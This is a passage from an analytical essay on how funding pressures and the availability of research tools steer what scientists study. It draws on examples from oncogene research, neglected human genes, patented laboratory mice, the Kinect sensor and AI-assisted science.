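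The NCI's budget was about $1.3 billion in 1987. Even if the NCI had supplied all of that year's oncogene money, it would have been about 8% of the institute's budget, so the field had certainly not committed everything to oncogenes. Some institutions went further. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, the country's oldest and largest cancer centre, moved from immunology to molecular biology and replaced its leaders accordingly.

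### Quick results and young scientists

Fujimura's interviews explain the appeal of oncogene research better than the budgets do. One scientist said the field was surging because the work was doable and gave quick results, and he blamed funders rather than researchers. A tumour virologist told her that sponsors wanted progress within "a political time span" and would not fund anyone who asked them to wait five years. Most oncogene researchers published between two and fifteen articles a year, depending on their rank, laboratory size and number of collaborators.

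For some researchers, the next experiment was obvious. At the end of 1983, one described to Fujimura a routine of identifying the protein involved in turning a cell cancerous, cloning its gene, and then sequencing the gene. "You can always find money to sequence," he said. He admitted that this might not solve the cancer problem, though it would yield some information. His project was very likely to produce a sequence but much less likely to help cure anyone.

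A senior investigator thought that young scientists suffered most from this. A new assistant professor, he said, is given the department's chores and must also win a grant. The grant requires preliminary data, which he has to produce quickly and with very little money. So he avoids the fundamental problems, which are very difficult, and adds a small piece to a "well-plowed field". The investigator thought the resulting research was more superficial than it should be, and bad for science. Alon's advice to start with an easy problem was meant for beginners. If this investigator was right, the grant system kept scientists on easy problems well after they had stopped being beginners.

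A graduate student who had worked on cellular immunology told Fujimura that he changed his thesis topic to an oncogene because his professor said, "There's the funding, go for it." He reasoned, perhaps optimistically, that he could change again later if the work turned out not to matter. Fujimura stresses that changing a line of research is expensive, because it means learning new skills, hiring people and buying equipment.

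Not everyone Fujimura interviewed saw a conflict between doable and fundamental work. For one scientist, who came from protein biochemistry, the new methods made a more fundamental question doable. He said that his old methods let him describe what was going on in a cell, whereas genetics let him change one component and find out whether the cell needed it. He said there was as yet no other way to approach such questions in animal and tumour cells. Fujimura reports that almost all her interviewees shared this excitement about molecular biology, whatever they thought about its uses. She doesn't count how many had given up a harder or more important problem to join, so her interviews establish that the pressure existed but not how often it determined which problem a scientist chose.

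### Whether the field chose badly

Some of the theory's promoters hoped for a common explanation of cancer and perhaps a common cure. Nobody has found such a cure, but oncogene research did lead to drugs that act on the products of particular genes. US regulators approved trastuzumab in 1998 for breast cancers with extra copies of the HER2 gene, and imatinib in 2001 for chronic myeloid leukaemia. Imatinib blocks an overactive enzyme that the leukaemia cells make from two accidentally joined genes. Virologists had first found one of these genes, ABL, in a mouse leukaemia virus. The disease used to kill most patients within several years, but most who take imatinib now live with it for many years.

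Other oncogenes took far longer to yield a treatment. Researchers found mutated RAS genes in human tumours in 1982 and sequenced them quickly, but the first drug aimed directly at a mutated RAS protein did not reach patients until 2021. The package had made genes easy to find and sequence, but it was much less help to chemists looking for a molecule that would fit the protein. A sponsor in 1983 could easily have assumed that because the genes were found and sequenced quickly, a drug would soon follow.

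Some approaches that lost support have also done well. In 2011 US regulators approved ipilimumab, which treats melanoma by releasing a brake on immune cells, and related drugs now treat many other cancers. Sloan-Kettering's turn away from immunology therefore looks less wise than it did in 1987. Virologists linked cervical cancer to papillomaviruses, and a vaccine followed in 2006. Chemotherapy remains a standard treatment. Fujimura's claim that there were no cures or reliable treatments for solid tumours was too bleak even then, because surgeons cured many early tumours and drug combinations that included cisplatin already cured most men with advanced testicular cancer.

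These successes also relied on recombinant DNA, though. Immunologists used gene cloning to find and study the molecules that restrain immune cells, and manufacturers of the papillomavirus vaccine make its protein in genetically altered cells. The methods proved useful well beyond the theory that helped to promote them. The later history therefore supports the decision to invest in the methods more clearly than it supports putting oncogenes ahead of immunology or virology.

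Taking up oncogenes still seems like a reasonable choice, since the evidence for them was growing, the experiments were cheap, and scientists could finally study human cancer genes directly. The concern is that so many people made the same choice for the same reasons. To get some young scientists to attempt harder problems, a funder would have had to pay them for longer and ask for less preliminary data, and Fujimura's interviewees didn't think their funders would do so.

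Fujimura's evidence can't show what cancer research would have achieved if it had spread its money differently, or whether scientists joined oncogene research because the evidence convinced them or because the work was easy. Between 1981 and 1984 the tools became cheap and the findings became more impressive, so both kinds of scientist look the same in the NIH figures. Some of the people she interviewed gave both reasons. Comparing laboratories that had equal access to recombinant DNA but different views of the theory would help. Fujimura says in a note that only further studies can establish whether packages matter as much in other scientific bandwagons.

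Fujimura and colleagues hold that sociologists should describe how scientists negotiate over a disputed finding without deciding who is right, so that they don't treat today's winners as if they had been bound to win. She therefore deliberately says little about how good the evidence for oncogenes was in 1982, which we would need to know to judge whether scientists were right to act on it. She does warn that anyone who enters new territory will probably find something interesting. If so, a stream of novel results was weak evidence that the theory was correct.

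Fujimura extended the study in *Crafting Science* (1996), which describes how cancer, long regarded as a varied set of diseases that shared uncontrolled cell growth, came to be defined within a decade as a disease of the genes. Under that definition, a newly sequenced gene counts as progress on cancer whether or not a doctor can use it. *Review of Joan M. Fujimura, Crafting Science* calls the book "bloodless", partly because it leaves out the patients whose blood and tumours the scientists were using, and criticises it for discussing how some cancer research becomes a priority "without a moral perspective". The criticism is fair if the question is whether the field chose well, since patients had the most to lose from a bad choice. It does less damage to Fujimura's explanation of how the field chose, because patients rarely decided which gene a laboratory would clone.

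### Adjusting tools and problems to each other

Scientists also alter their tools to suit the problems they want to study. In *The Right Tools for the Job* (1992), a collection of studies of the twentieth-century life sciences, Adele Clarke and Fujimura argue that no tool is inherently right for a job. Scientists adjust the tool, the job and their idea of a good result until the three fit together. The makers of oncogene probes, for example, designed them around particular hypotheses about what causes cancer, so a laboratory that ordered one also took on part of the research question.

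Clarke had found similar adjustments among reproductive biologists in the early twentieth century. Fujimura and colleagues recount that some had to suspend experiments because they had no regular supply of fresh ovaries, and that the companies selling biological materials expanded to meet the demand. But when biologists could not get the species they wanted, they studied one that was easy to obtain and used the results to build theories about the others. This is a risk of the streetlight effect, because a convenient animal may reproduce quite differently from the species the theory is supposed to cover.

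The historian Robert Kohler's *Lords of the Fly* (1994) tells a longer story of this kind about the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Laboratories first adopted the fly largely because it was cheap, bred quickly and suited student projects. Thomas Hunt Morgan, a biologist at Columbia University, took it up partly to study evolution, hoping to see new mutations appear. From 1910 his group found so many mutant flies that they could hardly keep up. They turned to gene mapping, which could use all the mutants. They crossed the flies and worked out from the offspring where each gene lay on the chromosomes.

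The flies were not yet good enough for this because stocks differed in hidden ways that distorted the results. The group bred them until the crosses gave clean, comparable numbers. They sent the improved stocks free to other laboratories, much as the oncogene researchers later did with their probes, and fly genetics spread with the stocks. By then the laboratory fly was excellent for mapping genes but no longer showed well how flies vary in nature. When Theodosius Dobzhansky, who had worked in Morgan's group, began studying evolution in natural populations in the 1930s, he collected a different species from the wild.

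## Human genes: why most research goes to a minority of them

Humans have about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins, and biologists study a small minority of them far more than the rest. Knorr-Cetina and Fujimura could ask individual scientists why they had taken up a problem, but they couldn't measure how often others in the field chose the same way. Such patterns are easier to measure in gene research because public databases link each gene to the papers that mention it. The counts show that biologists tend to stay with genes that are convenient and already familiar. It is harder to tell whether a lack of tools causes the neglect of other genes, since laboratories mostly make tools for the genes they already study.

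### How unequal the attention is

*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that 5% of protein-coding genes accounted for half of the publications. Another 27% had each received less than the equivalent of one full paper, counting a paper on ten genes as a tenth of a paper for each. Biologists had reported on only 16% of the genes by 1991, but those genes still took up 49% of the literature in 2015. The inequality stayed about the same after 2000, although biologists by then had a draft list of the genes from the Human Genome Project.

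Drug developers have also concentrated on familiar targets. According to *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023), clinical trials have targeted only 12% of human proteins, and 22% of those that a drug could plausibly act on. Of the 339 new drugs tested in trials between 2011 and 2020, only 88 targeted a protein that no earlier drug had.

Some inequality in how much genes are studied is sensible. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* argues that studying every gene equally would be inefficient and practically infeasible. TP53, which is mutated in about half of human cancers, should have more papers than the gene that determines whether earwax is wet or dry. But it is hard to tell how much of the gap in research between genes reflects a difference in importance.

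### Predicting attention from a gene's properties

Stoeger and colleagues asked how well they could predict the number of publications about a gene from its physical, chemical and biological properties alone. They collected 430 features of genes from 36 data sources. They calculated some from the gene's sequence, such as its length and its protein's electric charge. Others came from experiments covering the whole genome, such as how much RNA (the working copy of a gene) each tissue contains, or how cells fare without the gene. A third of the genes lacked at least one feature, so the main model covers only the other 12,948. The excluded genes tended to have fewer papers, and they include many of the most neglected.

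Their method, gradient boosting, builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained it on a random 90% of the genes, predicted the remaining 10%, and repeated this at least 400 times. They then compared the predicted and actual rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Prediction | Information used | Correlation |
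|---|---|---|
| Number of publications | 430 features | 0.64 |
| Number of publications | Features and year of the first paper on the gene | 0.75 |
| Number of publications | Features and years of the first papers on related genes in other species | 0.81 |
| Number of publications | Features and number of papers on related genes | 0.87 |
| Year of first paper | 430 features | 0.48 |
| Year of first paper | Features and years of the first papers on related genes | 0.71 |
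| US government (NIH) funding | Features and years of the first papers on related genes | 0.70 |
| US government (NIH) funding | The same, plus known links to diseases | 0.73 |
| US government (NIH) funding | Known links to diseases alone | 0.43 |

Just 15 of the 430 features gave a correlation of 0.61. They included the amount of RNA or protein that the gene produces, the gene's length, how strongly the protein repels water, and whether the protein carries a signal that sends it into the cell's export system. Most of the 15 affect how easily biologists could find and handle a protein with older methods. A cell that makes a lot of a protein gives them more to purify, and a protein that repels water is hard to dissolve. But several measure how badly people or cells tolerate mutations in the gene. A gene that we can't do without may attract research because it matters, so even the 0.64 correlation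 doesn't reflect convenience alone.

Information about related genes in other species greatly improved the predictions. Papers that first reported a human gene cited work on non-human genes unusually often. The mouse accounted for 37% of those citations, the fruit fly for 22% and baker's yeast for 10%. Morgan's cheap, fast-breeding fly may therefore have influenced which human genes biologists found first. The 0.87 figure needs more caution, because many laboratories study a mouse gene to understand the human one, so the two publication counts partly measure the same interest.

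The funding result is also partly a product of the method. Stoeger and colleagues divided each grant among its papers and then among the genes in them, which produced a correlation of 0.95 between a gene's funding and its number of publications. Disease links added little to the model, which is a more interesting result. The model also helped predict drug development. Among genes with a reported role in disease, those it predicted would be discovered early were more likely to have an approved or experimental drug.

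The researchers judged a gene's importance by two kinds of evidence. One was whether healthy people almost never carry a broken copy of the gene, which suggests that losing it does harm. The other was whether genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people, had linked the gene to a disease or other trait. The most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely as the least-studied to have such evidence, but the researchers report a 13-fold difference in attention. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the difference in attention is larger than the difference in importance. Both measures record only whether the evidence exists, so they don't show whether TP53 matters twice as much as another disease gene or a hundred times as much.

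Individual cases of neglect, such as the gene C1orf106, are more persuasive. This gene had the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, but biologists had only recently followed it up. They found that it helps keep the junctions between cells stable. Stoeger and colleagues also found that 83% of the genes without a full paper had some data that could help an experimenter get started. Biologists could apparently have studied many neglected genes with existing methods.

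### Where neglected genes drop out

Genome-wide experiments were supposed to correct this focus on a minority of genes, because they test thousands of genes without anyone choosing them in advance. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) asked why the experiments had not done so. The experiments might rarely identify neglected genes, researchers might leave those genes out of their papers, or later scientists might ignore them.

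Richardson and colleagues collected 909 studies of four types: genome-wide association studies, studies of which genes change their activity, searches for proteins that bind to a chosen protein, and screens that disable genes with the gene-editing tool CRISPR to see what happens. They called a gene a "hit" if it passed the experiment's statistical test, and counted it as highlighted if the paper's title or abstract named it.

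| Type of study | Studies | Hit genes | Highlighted by the authors | Highlighted in papers citing the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) | 692 (3.8%) |
| CRISPR screens | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) | 19 (0.2%) |
| Protein binding | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) | 407 (5.1%) |
| Genome-wide association | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) | 319 (30.6%) |

The small percentages are less surprising given that an abstract has room for only a few genes and that the gene-activity studies together flagged about nine in ten protein-coding genes. The choice of which hits to highlight matters more. In the gene-activity and CRISPR studies, the hits as a whole had received about as much attention as protein-coding genes in general, but the highlighted ones were much better studied. Later papers repeated this selection or corrected it only slightly. Most of the loss of less-studied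 genes therefore happens between the experiment and the write-up, though the databases can't show whether authors drop a gene when planning follow-up experiments or when writing the abstract.

Richardson and colleagues found no citation penalty for studying obscure genes, though authors might avoid these genes because they expect one. Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically gathered more citations than papers on popular ones, and for genome-wide studies the choice of genes made no clear difference. These findings cover only projects that ended in a paper. Stoeger and colleagues had earlier found that junior scientists who published on the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to go on to lead a laboratory. Both results could be true if papers on obscure genes are cited well but the projects fail more often or take longer.

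Richardson and colleagues then searched the literature for explanations and tested 45 factors. Of these, 33 were associated with a gene being highlighted in at least one type of study. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether Addgene, a repository that distributes materials between laboratories, had a plasmid for the gene. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they grow. With a ready-made plasmid, a laboratory can put the gene into cells, make them produce its protein and start changing it, without first building the DNA. A follow-up experiment might then begin within weeks.

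Richardson and colleagues suggest that a plasmid may be in the catalogue because many groups already work on the gene and make materials for it. They don't conclude that having a plasmid causes a gene to get more attention. Among the factors they measured on a scale, the most informative was how many papers a gene already had. But they tested each factor separately, so we can't tell whether a plasmid would still make a difference between two equally popular genes.

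### Tools follow attention as well as cause it

It is hard to tell from total numbers of papers and tools whether a gene is studied more because it matters more or because its tools came first. Suppose genes A and B matter equally, but A has ten papers and B has two because somebody happened to make an antibody for A first. If each new paper goes to A or B in proportion to the papers each already has, A's expected share stays at 83%. Years later, A will have more papers, antibodies and plasmids. The same would be true if A had deserved five times as much attention from the start and had acquired its tools only because people were studying it.

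The features in Stoeger and colleagues' model partly avoid this problem, because a gene's popularity can't change its length or how much of its RNA the liver produces. But these features describe how easy a gene is to study, not whether anyone has made a tool for it.

The best evidence on tools comes from *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011), which looked at families of similar proteins. Among the 518 human kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on and off, the 50 or so most popular received 84% of citations up to 2002. The same kinases still received 74% in 2009, although researchers had published a list of the whole family in 2002. The same six researchers also made their case in a 2011 *Nature* comment led by Aled Edwards, *Too many roads not taken*.

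Their most useful case was the 48 nuclear receptors, proteins that control genes when a hormone or similar small molecule binds to them. Biologists discovered about 30 of these at roughly the same time in the mid-1990s, without knowing what they did or what naturally bound to them. All of them looked like promising drug targets. Companies tried to find a chemical probe for each one (a small molecule that activates or blocks that particular protein) but succeeded for only some. This is close to the comparison we want, because the receptors started out alike and the difficulty of the chemistry partly determined which ones got a probe.

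By 2009, each of the 19 most-cited receptors had chemical tools, but only two of the other 29 had a high-quality tool that anyone could buy. Chemists had described molecules for several of the less-cited receptors, but these worked poorly in cells or were not for sale. The timing is also consistent with tools attracting research, since citations to a receptor tended to rise relative to the others when a tool for it came out. Before the tools existed, interest grew fastest in receptors with genetic links to disease.

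Isserlin and colleagues admit that they can't separate causation from correlation. The 19 include the oestrogen and androgen receptors, which were popular long before 1995, so the contrast exaggerates the effect of probes on receptors that were less studied then. Companies may also have worked harder on the receptors they thought most promising, and suppliers prefer to stock what sells. A receptor that readily binds small molecules may be more interesting to physiologists as well as easier for chemists to work with. Edwards directed the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), a non-profit that produces research tools, so he had a professional interest in the conclusion. I still give this case more weight than the plasmid result, because the receptors had a similar start and the analysis follows them over time.

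By contrast, few chemicals act on only one type of ion channel, a protein that lets charged particles through cell membranes. Citations for ion channels mostly followed links to disease. Biologists do seem to respond to medical importance, at least where good tools don't make some proteins easier to study than others.

COVID-19 offered another test because it was a new disease that researchers could study with existing tools. In *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, Stoeger and Amaral (2020) compared the human genes mentioned in 10,395 research papers published by mid-October 2020 with the genes that four genome-wide datasets had linked to infection. Depending on the dataset, 56% to 71% of the genes linked to infection did not appear in any of the papers. Only 29% to 44% did, compared with 19% of all protein-coding genes.

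The genes that did appear were mostly well studied already. Their median publication rank, in work unrelated to COVID-19, was higher than that of 80% of human genes. In three of the four datasets, the ignored genes were also less likely to have a recorded antibody that laboratories had used to detect their proteins. Research on COVID-19 can't have produced many of those antibodies in the time available, so it is less likely that they were merely a result of the attention the genes received.

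Earlier knowledge could still explain both. Biologists had made tools for interleukin 6 because it drives inflammation, and it was reasonable to study it early because severe COVID-19 causes inflammation. Ten months was also a short time to start work on an unfamiliar gene. A mention can also mean little. C-reactive protein, for example, the second most prominent gene product in the papers, is a routine blood marker. Stoeger and Amaral accept that nobody could yet say how important each gene was. In an emergency, starting with proteins for which drugs already exist seems sensible to me, even if it leaves good targets for later.

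### Whether the popular genes deserve it

Richardson and colleagues' comparison provides some evidence about importance, since the highlighted and ignored genes had passed the same kind of statistical test, and the pattern held when the researchers changed the threshold. But a hit may be more credible if the gene has a long research history, because genome-wide experiments produce false positives, and a gene that earlier work has linked to the same process is less likely to be one. An author who highlights such a gene may be weighing the evidence sensibly, though if every author does so, a new gene never gets the research history that would make it credible.

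The most recent study, *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle the question. It compared the 500 most-studied genes with random samples from above and below rank 10,000. To measure how strongly natural selection has preserved each protein, it compared the human and macaque versions of the gene using dN/dS, the rate of DNA changes that alter the protein divided by the rate of those that don't. A lower ratio means that selection has removed more of the changes that alter the protein. The median was 0.077 for the most-studied genes and 0.131 for the sample from below rank 10,000. The most-studied genes were also nearly four times as active on average across tissues.

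Eswaran and colleagues lean towards convenience as the reason biologists favour certain genes, but their data also fit the view that biologists study the right ones, because selection preserves proteins that matter. The convenience explanation is that a well-preserved gene usually has a counterpart in the mouse, and an active gene is easier to detect.

They also fitted a regression to 17,353 genes to predict publications from each gene's evolutionary age, activity and restriction to particular tissues. By my calculation from their coefficients, an increase of one standard deviation in log activity goes with about 60% more publications, the same increase in evolutionary youth with about 17% fewer, and in tissue restriction with only 3% fewer. The regression did not include dN/dS or the availability of tools, so it doesn't show whether either would matter after accounting for the other factors.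 Age is also a less consistent predictor than their summary suggests, because the sample from the rest of the top 10,000 was older on average than the 500 favourites.

Evidence that a gene is medically important can itself result from research attention. Eswaran and colleagues warn that a constantly studied gene is more likely to acquire an entry in a disease database. One would expect this to strengthen the connection between disease links and funding, which makes the weak connection in the 2018 study more striking.

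Research on popular genes can also still produce surprises. Dunham worked on the immune gene C4 as a graduate student, when its main functions seemed well established. Nearly thirty years later, other researchers showed that variation in C4 affects the risk of schizophrenia. They were following up the strongest genetic signal for the disease, which lay in a notoriously hard-to-study region. Dunham still thinks biologists are missing opportunities in other genes, but his example is a good reason not to judge a gene's remaining value by the number of papers about it.

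### Supplying the missing tools

If missing tools do hold research back, somebody has to make them for proteins that few people want to study. Edwards told Akst, in *Q&A*, that such a tool has no commercial value and that scientists struggle to justify making one, because they normally justify a project by the importance of its protein. He called this "a circular argument" and wanted funders to set aside money for making these tools. He acknowledged that many scientists would rather spend the money on excellent projects that are currently unfunded.

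Several funders and companies have tried to make research tools for neglected proteins. The NIH started Illuminating the Druggable Genome in 2014. According to *Target 2035*, the programme has been developing chemical tools, tests and knock-out mice for neglected members of three protein families that drugs can often act on. ReSOLUTE, a project on the proteins that carry substances across cell membranes, has made thousands of cell lines, and tests for most of that family. A cheaper approach is to reuse compounds that drug companies have published and abandoned. BioCentury's *Old PKIS, new probes* (2015) describes how an SGC-led partnership screened and shared kinase inhibitors of this kind.

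McManus and colleagues responded to Stoeger and colleagues' 2018 study in *Far away from the lamppost*, objecting that programmes for risky, exploratory work on neglected genes already existed. In their *Reply to "Far away from the lamppost"* (2018), Stoeger and colleagues welcomed those programmes but argued that research still needed to broaden. Their original analysis gives them some support, because the NIH's exploratory grants had favoured popular genes about as strongly as the rest of the literature did.

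Most human proteins still lack a good chemical probe. *The era of high-quality chemical probes* cites an estimate that only 795 have a small molecule good enough to study them with, and puts the average cost of developing a probe at more than $2 million. At that price, developing one for each of the others would cost roughly $38 billion. Target 2035, an initiative that aims to provide a tool for every human protein by that year, also accepts antibodies and less selective chemicals, which should cost less. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, can help chemists design a probe, but they still have to make and test it. *FAVA* notes that in January 2022, Illuminating the Druggable Genome still classed about 6,000 proteins as "dark", its category for the least understood proteins.

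Richardson and colleagues built a free program, *find my understudied genes*, to help scientists choose which genes to study. A scientist enters a list of hits and filters it by what the laboratory can do, such as working with mice or worms, and the program shows how many papers each selection already has. An early version led the team to *Sfpq*, a gene that nobody had studied in ageing. Because *Sfpq* helps cells copy long genes into RNA, they predicted that long genes would become less active with age. They found this in several species, and two other groups published similar findings within months. This early result is encouraging, but it comes from the program's own makers.

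These efforts have produced many tools, but the number of tools doesn't show whether they changed what biologists study. A fair test would compare equally neglected proteins for which a consortium either made a good probe or tried and failed, counting the papers on each group over the next ten years. Richardson and colleagues instead suggest testing the effect of visibility by including the names of randomly chosen hits in the abstracts of published genome-wide studies. If other laboratories then began studying those genes, low visibility would be at least part of the reason the genes had been neglected.

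## Engineered mice, a motion sensor and AI tools: what changes when a tool becomes available

Isserlin and colleagues could not tell whether chemical probes had drawn biologists to certain nuclear receptors or had been developed because biologists were already interested in them. Cause and effect are easier to separate when a tool suddenly becomes cheaper or easier to get for reasons that have little to do with the problems it helps researchers study. Economists have studied two such changes, one in the terms for using engineered mice and one in the cost of sensing motion, and found that research became more varied after both. A much larger study of the natural sciences reports that AI tools narrowed the range of research.

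### Comparing two changes

Most literatures grow over time, so an increase in research after a tool arrives may not be due to the tool. A difference-in-differences comparison takes the change in a group that got the tool and subtracts the change over the same years in a similar group that didn't. Suppose a company opens access to some of its engineered mice. The invented figures below are the average number of papers a year that cite each mouse's original description.

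| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened mice | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Other mice | 8 | 11 | +3 |
| Difference | 2 | 5 | +3 |

Annual citations rose by 6 for the opened mice and by 3 for the other mice, so the estimated effect of opening access is 3 citations a year. Comparing only the later years would give 5, because it would include the lead of 2 that the opened mice already had. Subtracting each group's starting point removes any lasting difference between the groups, even if nobody knows what caused it.

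The method assumes that the opened mice would also have gained 3 papers a year if nothing had changed. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether papers on the two groups of mice increased at the same rate in earlier years. The estimate can also mislead if scientists switch from one group of mice to the other. Suppose there are equally many mice of each kind, both kinds would have gained 4 papers a year, and the opening drew one paper a year away from each of the other mice. The numbers in the table would be the same, but only one of the three extra papers would be new research.

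### Patented mice

The chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to two important kinds of laboratory mouse. The OncoMouse carries an oncogene that makes it prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers delete a gene only in chosen tissues or at a chosen time. DuPont licensed both to academics on strict terms, including a claim on what came out of their later research. Russo reports in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* that scientists complained for months before the company came to terms with the NIH. NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) on Cre-lox took effect in July 1998, and NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999) on the OncoMouse followed a year later. The agreements gave NIH-funded researchers a free licence without the claim on later work, although BioCentury's *New model for academic licensing* lists some exceptions for Cre-lox, such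 as agricultural uses. Researchers could also get the mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit breeder.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008), in *Of Mice and Academics*, treated these agreements as a natural experiment. They collected more than 2,000 journal articles that each introduced an engineered mouse, about 10% of them on mice that the agreements covered, and compared how citations changed for covered and uncovered mice. They also recorded whether each citing paper had an author, institution, journal or keyword that had not appeared in earlier papers citing the same mouse article.

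Citations to the opened mice rose significantly relative to the other mice. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, quote a 2011 version of the mouse study in which the increase was 22% to 43%. Most of the additional citing papers came from institutions that had not cited the mouse before. Papers citing the opened mice also appeared in a wider range of journals and used many more new keywords.

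So the follow-on research became both larger and more varied, though the two changes are hard to separate. If a mouse leads to 30% more papers, some will probably appear in new journals and use new keywords, even if the average paper is no more original than before. This may not matter much if the aim is to explore what the mouse can do, because a new use is just as valuable when it comes from having more laboratories rather than more imaginative ones.

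The two agreements removed different obstacles. DuPont's terms had kept the distribution of Cre-lox mice very limited, whereas researchers could get OncoMice but had to sign further licences as their work moved towards applications. After the agreements, citations to Cre-lox mice rose in basic research journals, while citations to OncoMice rose in both basic and applied journals. This difference makes a causal explanation more convincing, because a general fashion for engineered mice wouldn't easily produce it.

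Interest in the mice might have accelerated even without the agreements, since the NIH presumably negotiated over these mice because many scientists wanted them. Murray and colleagues say that the timing and scope of the agreements surprised mouse geneticists, but the demand can't have been a surprise after months of complaints. A citation also doesn't prove that anyone used the mouse, and some of the extra papers may have come from laboratories that would otherwise have studied a different mouse.

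Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in the published version of the mouse study, found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This goes against a common argument for restricting access, which is that scientists will make fewer new tools if everyone else can use them freely. That argument belongs to what Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, calls the appropriability view, which focuses on who collects the returns from research.

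Academics' freedom to choose their own projects may help explain the variety. In the model behind the study, a scientist chooses between a practical route, which completes the next step with probability *p*, and an alternative that the scientist may enjoy more but that doesn't advance the original line of research. A company can insist on the practical route, but it must pay its scientists more to make up for the lost freedom. If *z* is the extra pay that would make up for taking the less attractive route, the company is the better place for a step only when *p* times the value of completing it exceeds *z*.

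Suppose a product worth 100 is four steps away, each step has a 50% chance of success, and *z* is 10. Ignoring wages, the last step passes the test because its expected value is 50, well above 10. The first step fails because three more steps must also succeed, which reduces its expected value to 6.25. Early ideas therefore suit universities, where the alternatives that academics pursue sometimes start a new line of research. Easier access to a tool lets more academics pursue such alternatives.

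### A games sensor in the laboratory

Microsoft launched the Kinect in November 2010 so that people could play video games on its Xbox console without a controller. It recorded people's movements in three dimensions and did much of the processing itself. Researchers had previously got such data by writing their own software for ordinary cameras or by buying specialised 3D cameras for $10,000 to $20,000, which still required them to write a good deal of software. The Kinect cost $150. Within a week, a Spanish student wrote a program that let other computers use its data. Microsoft had threatened to involve the police, but it soon dropped its objections.

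Furman and Teodoridis studied how this affected people who published in electrical engineering and computer science between 2007 and 2014. Their sample included 12,549 researchers who had published on motion sensing before the launch and 9,590 newcomers who did so only afterwards. They matched both groups with researchers who had similar earlier output, numbers of co-authors and breadth. They measured breadth with software that sorts abstracts into about 50 topics a year by which words occur together. The figures below are estimated increases relative to the matched researchers.

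| Yearly measure | Established in motion sensing | Newcomers | Newcomers, without their motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 9% | 65% | 36% |
| Topics, counting repeats | 8% | 65% | 36% |
| Different topics | 5% | 43% | 21% |
| Topics new since the previous year, weighted by distance | 7% | 66% | 22% |

The averages in Furman and Teodoridis let us check the largest effect by hand. Newcomers went from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, while their matched researchers fell from 1.09 to 1.02. The difference between these changes is 0.67 papers a year. In proportion, the newcomers rose by 57% and the others fell by 6%, so the newcomers ended up about 67% higher than they would have been had they followed the others. This is close to the 65% from the full model. (The paper describes 65% as three additional papers for every two, but it is about two for every three.)

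The newcomers covered more topics almost entirely because they published more papers. Dividing average topics by average papers, I find that topics per paper rose by 14% among both the newcomers and their matched researchers, so nothing in these figures suggests that the newcomers' individual papers broadened more than those of their matches. Covering more topics is still a real gain in variety, but it doesn't quite fit the paper's picture of scientists turning to more distant ideas.

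The study's definition of newcomers is a more serious weakness. Researchers count as newcomers because they published on motion sensing after the launch, so by definition they stayed active and took up something new. Anyone who happened to be productive in the few years after 2010 was also more likely to write at least one paper on motion sensing. Some of the 65% may therefore reflect how the group was selected rather than an effect of the Kinect. Leaving out their motion-sensing papers doesn't solve this, because a generally productive researcher would also publish more on other subjects. The timing of the effect, right after the launch, doesn't help much either, since the definition starts to apply at the same point.

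The results for established researchers are more trustworthy, because the study selected them by their work before the launch. They published 9% more and covered 8% more topics, which suggests that automating part of their work did not drive them out. One of them began adapting methods from computer vision to diagnose malaria and identify tumours.

There is also some evidence of newcomers that doesn't depend on the matching. Among authors who appeared in the publication database for the first time, the share with a motion-sensing paper was about 1% in each of the three years up to 2010 and reached 2.5% in 2014. Something drew people into the field, but this trend alone can't show that it was the Kinect.

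Furman and Teodoridis think the reduced need for skill mattered more than the lower price. Universities and companies with ample budgets had some of the largest increases in highly cited motion-sensing papers, and they could presumably have afforded the older cameras. But Furman and Teodoridis accept that they can't separate the effects of skill and price from each other or from the publicity around the launch. A laboratory with neither a programmer nor $10,000 to spare might have gained very little if only one of these obstacles had been removed.

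### AI across the natural sciences

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. They counted both neural networks and older statistical methods, such as support vector machines, as AI.

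To measure how wide a range of subjects a set of papers covers, they used another model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline, and measured the distance from the centre of each set to its furthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers, which covered a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 smaller fields.

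The abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics" goes further than this comparison supports. The study compares AI papers with other papers, but doesn't track a field before and after its scientists adopted AI. Adding AI papers to a field doesn't remove the papers already there, so the field would cover a narrower range of topics only if its scientists would otherwise have studied more remote ones. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have. Papers that share a method also tend to share vocabulary, which may be enough to bring them slightly closer together. It would help to know whether papers that use, say, electron microscopes are also 4% or 5% less spread out than the rest.

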